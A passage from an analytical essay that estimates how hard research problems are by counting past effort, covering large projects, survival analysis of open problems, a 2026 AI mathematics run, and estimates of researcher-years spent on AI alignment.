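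We should then update the weights on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the calendar version gave an 82% chance of that outcome, and the researcher-year version gave 65%. If the two start with equal weights, Bayes' rule lowers the researcher-year version's weight to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.82), or 44%, and the averaged chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 6.1% to 5.9%. The correction is larger when a unit had made success by 2020 look likely. A version of the computation count that treats one doubling of computation as a full doubling of researcher-years drops from a weight of 50% to 23%, and the average falls from 13% to 8.3%.

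Keeping the weights fixed would be inconsistent. Davidson gives the example of a button that either has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press or can never make one, with the two possibilities equally likely. Someone who keeps the weights equal even after silent presses will put the chance of a sound at 25% for every press. That implies a 58% chance of hearing a sound within three presses, although the chance that the button ever makes one is at most 50%.

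Averaging has weaknesses too. The result depends on which units people think to include, and including a fast-growing unit will usually raise it. The average also hides disagreement, since 8% could come from three units that all give 8% or from units that give 1%, 8% and 15%. And if progress needs both people and computation, a forecast based on only one of them is incomplete. Davidson suggested, but did not try, a combined unit in which a trial is a 1% increase in a weighted product of the two. With the equivalent years above, equal weights and the average of the two spending forecasts, this unit gives about 9%. Averaging the two forecasts gives the same result, so the choice between the methods hardly matters in this case.

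The choice of unit matters more to a funder. Under a calendar count, adding researchers doesn't raise the chance of success, because a year passes however many people are at work. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to calendar years and researcher-years, and is considering another 5,000 researcher-years on the problem that has already received 5,000. The extra work adds 13 percentage points to the chance of success when effort is counted in researcher-years and none when it is counted in calendar years, so the average gain is 6.5 points. That is a fair estimate for someone who doubts whether more people would help. A funder without that doubt should use researcher-years alone, even though an average over several units may still be the better way to forecast the date of a solution.

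## What past problems show when their effort is counted

Davidson compared units on an unsolved problem, so its difficulty was not known in any of them. Completed projects with good records have a known difficulty, but which one was hardest depends on the unit.

### Four large projects

The costs below are in 2020 dollars, adjusted roughly for consumer prices.

| Project | Calendar years | People | Cost |
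|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, to the first Moon landing | 8 (1961–1969) | 400,000 at the peak | $170 billion |
| Human Genome Project | 13 (1990–2003) | more than 2,800 researchers | $0.8–5 billion |
| LIGO, to the first gravitational wave | 43 (1972–2015) | about 1,000 researchers | $1.5 billion |
| Fusion power (unsolved) | more than 75 (since 1951) | no reliable total | more than $50 billion |

NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, about five sixths of it spent by the first landing. Including the later landings would raise the cost in the table to about $200 billion. NASA's figure of 400,000 people includes contractors' staff, many of whom built parts and did no research. If the average workforce over the eight years was half the peak, the landing took 400,000 / 2 × 8 = 1.6 million person-years.

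The US National Human Genome Research Institute puts the cost of the genome project at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, or about $5 billion in 2020 dollars. That paid for much besides sequencing, including mapping and work on other species. The institute estimates that producing the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion, which is the source of the lower figure in the table. The headcount comes from the 2004 paper on the finished sequence. The end date is debatable because the 2003 sequence covered only 92% of the genome. Another group filled in the rest in 2022, and counting that work would make the project 32 years long.

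LIGO, a pair of American detectors, measures tiny ripples in space. The National Science Foundation spent about $1.1 billion on it over four decades, and the discovery paper had about 1,000 authors. The first detection, in 2015, took 43 years if counted from Rainer Weiss's design study, or 21 if counted from the start of construction in 1994.

Cotton-Barratt's round figure of $5 billion a year for fusion gives $50 billion over ten years alone, so the true total must be higher if his figure is about right. Fusion is a censored case only if the problem is to build a working power station. If the problem is to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than lasers deliver to it, an American laboratory solved it in December 2022, although its lasers drew about a hundred times the pellet's output from the grid.

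LIGO's detection of gravitational waves looks five times as hard as landing on the Moon if we measure effort in years, but less than a hundredth as hard if we measure it in money. The Manhattan Project fits the same pattern as Apollo, with a huge workforce and even fewer years. Governments in a hurry spent heavily to save time, while LIGO's small field had decades to improve its lasers and mirrors. The genome project cost three times as much as LIGO if we count its whole budget, but perhaps half as much if we count sequencing alone.

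### Errors in the counts

To judge an open problem by past ones, we need a distribution of the past problems' difficulties, and errors in counting effort distort that distribution. Difficulties vary so much that their spread is easiest to measure in orders of magnitude, as the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm.

If all the counts are off by the same factor, the distribution shifts but keeps its width. For example, if every archive has lost two thirds of the work, every difficulty will appear to be a third of its true value, a shift of about half an order of magnitude. This doesn't matter if the count for the open problem is also a third of its true value. But if the open problem's records are complete, it will seem to have received a larger share of the usual effort than it really has.

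Independent errors make the distribution wider, because some counts are too high and others too low:

measured spread = √(true spread² + counting error²)

A counting error of 0.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of five, roughly the gap between the two costs of the genome project. If the true spread is 1.5 orders of magnitude, this error widens the measured spread to √(2.25 + 0.49), or about 1.66. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the wider spread raises the estimated chance that a problem is more than a hundred times as hard as the median from 9% to 11%.

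The correction reverses the sum:

true spread = √(measured spread² − counting error²)

The correction requires an estimate of the counting error, which cannot be derived from the difficulties alone. Two teams could count the same projects from separate records. If their errors are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the difference between their counts is √2 times the error of each, so a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude implies an error of about 0.7 in each count. If both teams rely on the same incomplete archive, their counts will agree too closely and the correction will be too small. The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated to difficulty. If the longest projects have lost the most records, the hardest problems will have the largest undercounts, and the measured spread may be too narrow.

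The same figures can be used to correct a single extreme estimate. Real differences account for 2.25 / 2.74, or 82%, of the measured variance. A project that looks 100 times as hard as average (2 orders of magnitude) is therefore probably only 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 orders of magnitude harder, or about 44 times as hard.

But the correction hardly matters with only five projects. Even if the data follow a bell curve, a measured spread of 1.66 from five cases is compatible with a true spread anywhere from about 1.0 to 4.8. Reducing the standard error to 10%, the size of the correction, takes about 50 cases.

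### Unsolved and forgotten problems

A list of past projects is rarely a random sample. People remember Apollo because it reached the Moon, and an equally expensive failure might have fewer books about it. But the list can also leave out quick successes, since a problem that someone solves in a week seldom becomes famous.

The table of projects shows how much a single censored case can matter. Its three completed projects took a median of 13 years. Adding fusion raises the median to 28 years, halfway between the genome project and LIGO. We can calculate this without knowing when fusion will succeed.

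Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, uses unsolved cases in the same way. Suppose people have solved five problems, after 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 researcher-years. Another five are still open after 200, 2,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 (all invented). The Kaplan–Meier method goes through the solutions in order of effort. At each one it takes the problems that received at least that much effort and calculates what share of them remained unsolved:

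new share unsolved = old share × (problems remaining − 1) / problems remaining

| Effort at solution | Problems with at least that much effort | Share unsolved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 300 | 8 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 68% |
| 3,000 | 5 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 36% |

The problem still open after 200 researcher-years counts as unsolved at 100, then leaves the sample because nobody knows whether another 100 would have solved it. The share unsolved first falls below half at 10,000 researcher-years, so that is the median difficulty. Dropping the open problems would give a median of 1,000, and treating them as solved at their current effort totals would give 2,500.

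The curve also implies that a new problem similar to those in the sample, if still unsolved after 1,000 researcher-years, has a 47% chance (1 − 0.36/0.675) of being solved by 10,000. The sample can't support estimates beyond 50,000 researcher-years, although more than a third of the problems may still be unsolved at that point.

The method assumes that problems which leave the sample early are no harder than those that stay, but people give up on problems that look hopeless. If work on the problem at 200 researcher-years stopped because every approach had failed, the true curve should be higher, and the method makes such problems look too easy. The method also cannot account for failures that nobody put on the list.

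### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics offers a larger sample because the dates when conjectures were posed and settled are usually known. The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* presents the results as a Kaplan–Meier curve, which includes the conjectures that are still open. An exponential with a half-life of 117 years fits the curve closely. Under this fit, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance (ln 2 / 117) of being solved in any given year, however old it is.

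Bergal warns that the half-life could be biased in either direction. It may be too short, because people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, or too long, because hard conjectures may be more notable. The last hundred years of the curve also rest on few data points. The half-life therefore describes remembered conjectures fairly well, but it is a much less certain guide to other conjectures.

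This steady yearly rate implies roughly logarithmic returns only if the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially. If that number had stayed constant, a steady chance per year would also be a steady chance per researcher-year, and returns would not diminish.

The data also fit the view that only calendar time matters. If mathematical effort grew by 4% a year (an invented figure), mathematicians did about 50 times as much work in the fifty years after 1950 as in the fifty years after 1850. If total effort determines when a conjecture is solved, conjectures from 1950 should have been solved much faster than those from 1850, unless they were harder or the extra mathematicians were spread over many more conjectures. The curve groups conjectures from all periods by age, so it can't show whether newer ones were solved faster. Separate curves for older and newer conjectures would help, though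 the samples might be too small.

Other fields provide some support for logarithmic returns. In *Part 4*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites drug approvals, quality of life, historical research progress and experience curves, which relate falling costs to cumulative production. But in many such series resources grew steadily, so it is hard to separate the effect of effort from that of time.

### Four thousand problems at once

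It would be better to give many problems the same amount of effort and record every failure. OpenAI came close to this in October 2026. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

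The model therefore made progress on 9.3% of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of these 372 problems, or about 234 (5.9% of the list), and solved special cases of another 27%.

Lists of attempts like this are rare. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's earlier results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If there were ninety such failures, the total cost per solution was up to $20,000.

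We can make this correction for the October run. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this costs between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computation, the run cost $0.4–4 million, or $1,100–11,000 for each problem with a result. Counting only the successful attempts would understate the effort per result by a factor of eleven.

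Equal effort also removes a bias that affects most histories of research. Mathematicians choose which problems to work on and when to stop, so a problem may have received little effort because it looked hopeless. If every problem gets the same effort, the failures are all censored at the same point, regardless of their prospects. Cotton-Barratt calls this approach "naive problem selection" and uses it to model people who cannot tell which problems are easy. However, OpenAI's figure of three hours is an average for the results, so we can only assume that the failures received the same.

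One run gives only one point on the curve. Suppose the difficulties are log-uniform and the easiest problem takes one minute of computation. Three hours is then 7.5 doublings from one minute, and the next doubling should bring results on another 50 problems. If the easiest problem takes an hour, three hours is only 1.6 doublings from an hour, and the next should bring results on about 235. Repeating the run on the unsolved problems with twice the computation would help decide between these cases.

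The success rate also depends on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast it with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They also report proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest, a success rate of at least 18%. That is twice the rate for the whole list, so the more important problems do not seem to have been harder for this model. A fixed public list would make such comparisons easier. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* proposes its own collection of open problems as a "denominator" for AI's results in mathematics.

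Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, the procedure or the training. The figure of 4,000 addresses the first complaint, but the other two are fair. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Its best-known result, which excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where they could lie, did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have taken far longer than the three-hour average. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, but even if 5% of the results were wrong, the success rate would fall only from 9.3% to 8.8%.

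The run shows the risk of extrapolating from calendar time. At a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians would need about ten years to settle 5.9% of a list of conjectures. The comparison is loose because the two lists differ, but the steady rate over past centuries clearly did not predict what happened when a new kind of labour arrived.

The run measured how much computation one model used on problems that people had left open, some after decades of work and others perhaps after a few afternoons. We cannot infer from this how many researcher-years the problems needed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raises the same question about earlier AI solutions, namely how hard people had already tried. If someone estimated the past human effort on each of the 4,000 problems, we could check whether the model failed more often on the ones people had tried hardest to solve.

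## How much alignment research has been done

Alignment is unsolved, so a count of past work gives only a lower limit on its difficulty. People have counted alignment researchers, grants and papers, and their totals depend heavily on how they defined alignment research.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines alignment research broadly to include any research on making and using AI systems that do what people intend, cause no harmful side effects and stay under human control. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from doing large unintended harm, and leaves out misuse, policy and general tests of ability. Most headcounts are for "AI safety", which often includes governance. The technical part of those headcounts is the closest thing to a count of alignment researchers.

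### Counts of people

The most widely used headcounts come from Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy. By September 2025 his estimates were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The curve he fitted to the technical headcount grows by 21% a year.

McAleese searched for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and found about 70 technical and 45 to 49 non-technical ones. He then looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn entries and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at its FTEs. For past years, he assumed every organisation had always been its present size.

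That assumption makes the early figures too high. Google DeepMind has 30 FTEs on the list, so the model gives it 30 in 2010, the year the company began. The model's total for 2015 was about 50, but a researcher who was in the field then remembered at most 30 people. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

The figures for 2025 are more likely to be too low than too high. The list gives OpenAI 15 technical safety researchers. Arb Research puts the safety teams of five large developers at under 5% of staff but doesn't give an exact share. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees, so even 1% would be 30 people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group listed with 10 FTEs, estimated that it had about 18. Some errors make the count too high. One organisation appears twice in an early version of the list, and a member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 non-technical FTEs thought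 that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

The list also misses people who work outside safety organisations. For example, it doesn't count the half an FTE contributed by a university researcher who spends half her time on new alignment methods. Several Chinese groups are missing too.

One reader noticed that the revisions always went upwards. McAleese's 2022 figures implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his 2025 figures imply more than 100. If each new count adds people who had already been working for years, the latest one probably misses some too, and the reader put the undercount at 50–100%. McAleese replied that part of the increase came from his change of method, because the 2022 model had assumed that organisations start with one person and grow steadily. The revisions are therefore weaker evidence of an undercount than they seem.

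80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* provides better evidence. It reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If the field had only 1,100 people in 2025 and grew by a fifth the next year, about three quarters of the people in it would have to be BlueDot alumni. That is hard to believe, because the field includes many senior academics and company researchers.

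Other estimates vary just as much. Hilton (2023) combined three methods in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

| Method | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| A database of people and organisations | 196 | 151 |
| A list of organisations plus a share of academic research | 580 | 100 |
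| McAleese's 2022 list, slightly adjusted | 267 | 81 |

The geometric means are about 310 and 110, and Hilton settled on a total of 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. The method that includes an allowance for academics gives by far the highest technical figure. Hilton excluded people still in training and work that reduces the risk only indirectly. He also estimated that about 800 people were in supporting roles, though his interval ran from 2 to 2,357.

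80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* calls 1,100 a probable undercount and estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks of all kinds. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control alone at about 1,000. McAleese's 600 would have grown to about 730 by late 2026. The 1,000 figure is nearly 40% higher, which implies that McAleese's count was too low. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number working on misalignment is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He adds that 80,000 Hours commissioned a newer estimate, which is unpublished.

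MATS, which runs a research fellowship, paid for a census of the field in spring 2026 but has yet to publish the results. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor who compiled the census, describes some of the difficulties of counting. One funder held senior positions at four organisations. Another organisation spends perhaps 10–25% of its effort on AI and the rest on problems such as pandemics and climate. The total also leaves out the contractor, who spent weeks on the project.

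### From headcounts to researcher-years

If technical staff have always grown by 21% a year, the total follows from the r/g shortcut with the continuous growth rate:

600 / ln 1.21 = 600 / 0.191 = about 3,100 researcher-years by September 2025

At 21% annual growth, half of the total research effort falls in the last 3.6 years. But the model behind the 21% figure overestimates the size of the early field, so it understates growth and overstates the total.

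McAleese's list gives each organisation's founding year and size, which allows a check. Multiplying each organisation's size by its age and adding the results gives about 2,900 researcher-years, assuming each has always been its present size. If each instead grew steadily from nothing, the total is half that, about 1,450. The true total for the listed staff is probably between the two, since many organisations grow quickly and then level off.

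A third method interpolates between estimates made at different dates: 30 technical researchers in 2015, 50 in 2020, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Assuming smooth growth between these dates, and guessing 100 researcher-years for everything before 2015, the total is about 1,900 researcher-years, nearly 1,300 of them after 2022. The jump between 2020 and 2022 partly reflects a more thorough search, so this total may also be too low. A slow start fits the publication record. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that research activity had increased significantly only since 2015.

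Calculating a growth rate from two different people's counts can badly distort it. 80,000 Hours reports that the whole field grew by 3,000% between 2017 and 2025, or 54% a year. This compares Todd's figure for 2017 with McAleese's for 2025, and some of the difference comes from who did the counting.

Non-technical staff add to this total. McAleese estimates that their number grew by roughly 30% a year, so a headcount of 500 implies about 1,900 researcher-years (500 / ln 1.3). An estimate based on his list of organisations is between 1,200 and 2,400, again depending on how the organisations grew.

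| Assumptions | Researcher-years by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Listed technical staff, steady growth from each founding date | 1,450 |
| Technical estimates from different dates, joined up | 1,900 |
| 600 technical FTEs, always growing by 21% | 3,100 |
| The joined-up estimates, doubled for an undercount | 3,800 |
| 600 FTEs and 21% growth, plus 50–100% | 4,700–6,300 |
| Technical and non-technical staff, both doubled | 10,000 |

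A reasonable range for the total is 1,500 to 10,000, with 4,000 as a middle figure for technical work. The middle figure assumes a slow start, which lowers the total, and a large undercount, which raises it. Another 15 months of growth at 21% a year would raise all three totals by about 27% by the end of 2026.

None of them properly accounts for trainees. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people enter the field, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. Programmes vary, but if we assume each fellow works for three months, that makes 500 researcher-years, compared with about 730 from the listed technical staff. However, fellows spend much of their time learning, and their time would have less weight in a talent-weighted count.

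### Grants and papers

Grant records suggest a total near the lower end of the range. By about 2024, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, had given the field about $336 million. Three smaller funds had together given about $95 million, bringing the total to roughly $430 million. Taxes, offices and computing raise the cost of a non-profit researcher to about twice their salary, so at a salary of $150,000 the grants would have paid for about 1,400 person-years. Bloom and colleagues would instead divide the $430 million by a graduate wage of $100,000, which gives 4,300 effective researcher-years.

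These sums include grants for policy, events and training, and leave out companies and most government-funded academics. An estimate of $32 million a year for four companies is based on guesses at the size of their safety teams, multiplied by a cost per person, so it can't be used to check the headcount. Including large donations can also be misleading. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, received $665 million in cryptocurrency. Adding it would raise the total 2.5-fold, whether or not the institute spent any of it on research.

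Only partial data is available for the last two years. The *ai safety funder bulletin* reports that the largest funder's AI programme lists 184 grants in 2025 and 46 so far in 2026. The 2025 grants would be worth over $300 million at the funder's earlier average for AI safety grants, $1.67 million, but only $47 million at the earlier median of $257,000, so the number of grants is a poor guide to the amount of research. UK AISI's Alignment Project has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 grants. If a researcher-year costs £200,000 (also an assumption), the whole fund will pay for 135 researcher-years.

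The number of alignment papers has grown much faster than the number of researchers. *Understanding AI alignment research*, an analysis of preprints and of posts on the Alignment Forum (a website for researchers), found fewer than 20 new items in 2017 and over 400 in 2022, which is growth of about 82% a year. The number of posts, which can take only an afternoon to write, grew much faster than the number of preprints.

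Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted only formal papers. She had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. By this measure, 59% of safety research since 2020 took place in 2025. If research had grown at the same rate as staff, 21% a year, that share would be 25%. The number of safety researchers may have grown faster than McAleese's curve, but some of the papers must come from people who used to call their work something else, or who moved into a newly fashionable subject for one project.

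At the earlier estimate for computer science of about 0.6 researcher-years per paper, the 1,282 papers represent 770 researcher-years, and all six years' papers represent 1,300. The first figure is close to the headcount of 600. But the conversion assumes that authors spend 30% of their time on research, and a paper that gets into a leading conference probably takes more work than an average preprint. It also leaves out rejected papers and whatever the companies publish elsewhere. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in the long reports that accompany its models.

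The count also depends on how thoroughly people search. According to its *Methodology* page, the review had about 800 links in 2025, up from 300 in 2024, while the field grew by around 20% a year. Growth alone would have brought the total to 360 links, so the remaining 2.2-fold increase came from a more thorough search or wider coverage. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found 693 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, 255 of them from companies. Silva's total for 2020–2024 is similar, at about 900, but it measures something different because it concentrates on highly capable systems, while the 693 papers cover the reliability of chatbots in general.

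### What counts as alignment work

The biggest dispute is over whether to count reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and is used on most leading models. Arb Research groups it with similar methods under "iterative alignment", done by the teams that refine a model after its main training. It estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on this "in some sense". Including them would nearly double the technical headcount for 2025. If we assume, purely for illustration, that these teams grew steadily from nothing in 2020, they would add about 1,250 researcher-years.

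RLHF could count as alignment research because it makes models do what people ask, which is what UK AISI's definition requires, and 80,000 Hours lists it among the technical approaches to safety. If it keeps working for much more capable systems, the people who refined it will have done a large part of the work of aligning them. The argument for leaving it out is that companies need it to make a product they can sell, so they would pay for it even if they weren't worried about alignment. It may also stop working when models produce output that people can't judge, as 80,000 Hours warns.

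Motive is a poor test here, for the same reason it was with Wiles and the modularity conjecture. A better test is Cotton-Barratt's replacement rule, which counts only the work that alignment researchers would otherwise have had to do themselves. If that is a fifth of the work (an invented share), the 500 people count as 100. Someone who expects RLHF to fail on future systems should use a much smaller share, so this part of the count depends on how one expects alignment to be solved.

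Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. McAleese assigns about 120 of the roughly 600 technical FTEs to interpretability organisations, so excluding them would cut the headcount by a fifth. Developers can use interpretability to find ordinary faults in a product, but it might also reveal a model's hidden goals. Robustness research is meant to keep models working on unusual or hostile inputs, and much of it concerns narrow systems such as image classifiers. Silva put robustness and explanation of narrow models in a separate class. Hilton used a different criterion, leaving out engineers who built systems that safety researchers might use but didn't build them mainly for that purpose.

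Preference alignment, which trains models to match people's preferences, is a large enough field that whether it counts as alignment research matters for the total. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that it passed 200 papers a year by 2025. Many of these papers aim to make answers more helpful and never mention future risks.

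In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) suggests a more useful division. Empirical research is designing and running experiments, given some idea of what to aim for. Conceptual research is trying to work out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct work is making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data. He compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering.

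The existing tallies measure these three very unequally.

| Tally | Size | Mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at ten conferences, 2025 | 1,282 | Empirical research |
| Listed technical staff, 2025 | 600 FTEs | Empirical research, some conceptual |
| Listed staff in agent foundations and theory, 2025 | 12 FTEs | Conceptual research |
| Staff who refine models after training, 2025 | over 500 FTEs | Direct work |
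| Listed non-technical staff, 2025 | 500 FTEs | Policy and governance |

Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which suit experiments better than questions about what to measure. By one estimate, over 80% of full-time safety researchers do empirical work. The third row covers four groups in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents: Dovetail Research (5 FTEs), the Alignment Research Center (4), CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1). Together with MIRI, whose technical work is listed as ending in 2024, they account for about 290 researcher-years, or 10% of the total for listed staff, if each group was always the same size. But 240 of those researcher-years are MIRI's, which assumes ten people a year since 2000, surely too many for its early years. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work, and many empirical teams design their own benchmarks,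 so conceptual work also goes on outside these groups.

If the hard part of alignment is conceptual, most of the 4,000 researcher-years count as indirect effort, and the problem has received a few hundred researcher-years of direct work. If the hard part is engineering, the 4,000 figure leaves out most of the people who do that engineering.

### The chance of success under each total

The next table applies the log-uniform formula to the low, middle and high totals, with upper limits of 1,000,000 researcher-years, as in earlier examples, and 100,000. Both limits are guesses, and all the chances assume that alignment is soluble.

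| Effort so far | Upper limit | Next doubling | Next 5,000 researcher-years | One more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,000,000 | 11% | 23% | 1 in 9,800 |
| 4,000 | 1,000,000 | 13% | 15% | 1 in 22,100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 15% | 9% | 1 in 46,100 |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 17% | 35% | 1 in 6,300 |
| 4,000 | 100,000 | 22% | 25% | 1 in 12,900 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 30% | 18% | 1 in 23,000 |

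For a funder, the range in past effort changes the value of one more researcher-year by a factor of four to five, more than the tenfold difference in the upper limit does. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the high total includes governance staff and so needs a higher upper limit that also covers governance.

Alignment research would look far more promising if we counted only conceptual work. With 300 researcher-years so far and a limit of 100,000, one more researcher-year would have a 1 in 1,700 chance of success, over seven times the chance under the middle total. This estimate holds only if conceptual work could solve the problem by itself. Cotton-Barratt comes close to that view, writing that automating conceptual research well would leave us "approximately done" because the same systems could then prepare the automation of everything else.

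The threshold model suits conceptual research best, because people need to find an answer only once. Direct work is more like proofreading, because people must repeat it for each new model, and Cotton-Barratt points out that methods that work on one generation of models may not work on the next. Developers have aligned many models well enough to sell them. Those may have been small successes or failures that nobody has noticed yet, depending on what the problem is.

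The model also assumes that people would recognise a solution. Cotton-Barratt thinks we could plausibly become better at training aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. In that case, researchers might pass the threshold without knowing it, or move away from it because they trust a misleading metric.

### Little effort so far

On these figures, alignment has received about 4,000 researcher-years of work, less than the roughly 6,000 person-years of work done at Los Alamos in three wartime years. Failure after that much work rules out only the easier possibilities. If the difficulty is at most a million researcher-years, the remaining range spans a factor of 250 and the median is about 63,000, which the field would reach in about 14 years if total effort grew by 21% a year. Lowering the limit to 100,000 would bring the median down to 20,000, which would take a little over eight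 years at the same growth rate. The count is therefore compatible with a problem that a modest expansion of the field would solve and with one that needs an effort on the scale of Apollo.

Comparisons with other problems do little to narrow down how much effort alignment needs. McAleese looked at earlier technical projects, which ranged from one person for Newton's law of gravitation to 400,000 for Apollo, and concluded that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major problem. A reader objected that too little effort would be much worse than too much, and pointed out that Britain alone had about 690,000 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, a majority of AI researchers rated alignment as harder or much harder than other problems in AI. This is evidence about alignment itself, though few of the researchers had worked on it.

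### AI labour and deadlines

Past totals may soon matter less, because AI systems can now do alignment research too, as the experiment by Chen and colleagues showed. 80,000 Hours puts the workforce in frontier AI research at under 10,000 people and argues that automation could enlarge it more than a hundredfold. If the workforce of 1,000 on alignment and control also grew a hundredfold, and an agent's year of work counted as a researcher-year, the field would match the middle estimate of all its past effort in 15 days. With a limit of a million researcher-years, the chance of success within a year would be 65% under the low total, 59% under the middle one and 52% under the high one, a spread of 13 percentage points.

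But the increase is unlikely to be even. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over empirical research first, because it needs nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate, because it has no reliable signal of progress to train on. If a tenth of the work is conceptual and stays at human speed, speeding up the rest a hundredfold would speed up the whole only about ninefold (Amdahl's law). Conceptual research would then be the part of the past total that still mattered, and existing counts measure it worst.

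If people have to solve alignment before AI systems become too powerful to control, the relevant figure is the chance that they succeed by then. Suppose the deadline is late 2029, four years after McAleese's count, and total effort grows by 21% a year until then. With a limit of a million, the chance is 12% for the low total, 14% for the middle one and 17% for the high one. At the 54% growth that 80,000 Hours' figures imply, the chance for the middle total would be 31%. This forecast therefore depends more on the growth rate than on past effort, even though the low and high totals differ nearly sevenfold.

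Alignment may also get harder before the deadline. Methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones, so a field that grows by a fifth each year could still fall behind if AI systems improve faster than that. The total of past researcher-years cannot show this, because it rises even when the remaining work is growing.
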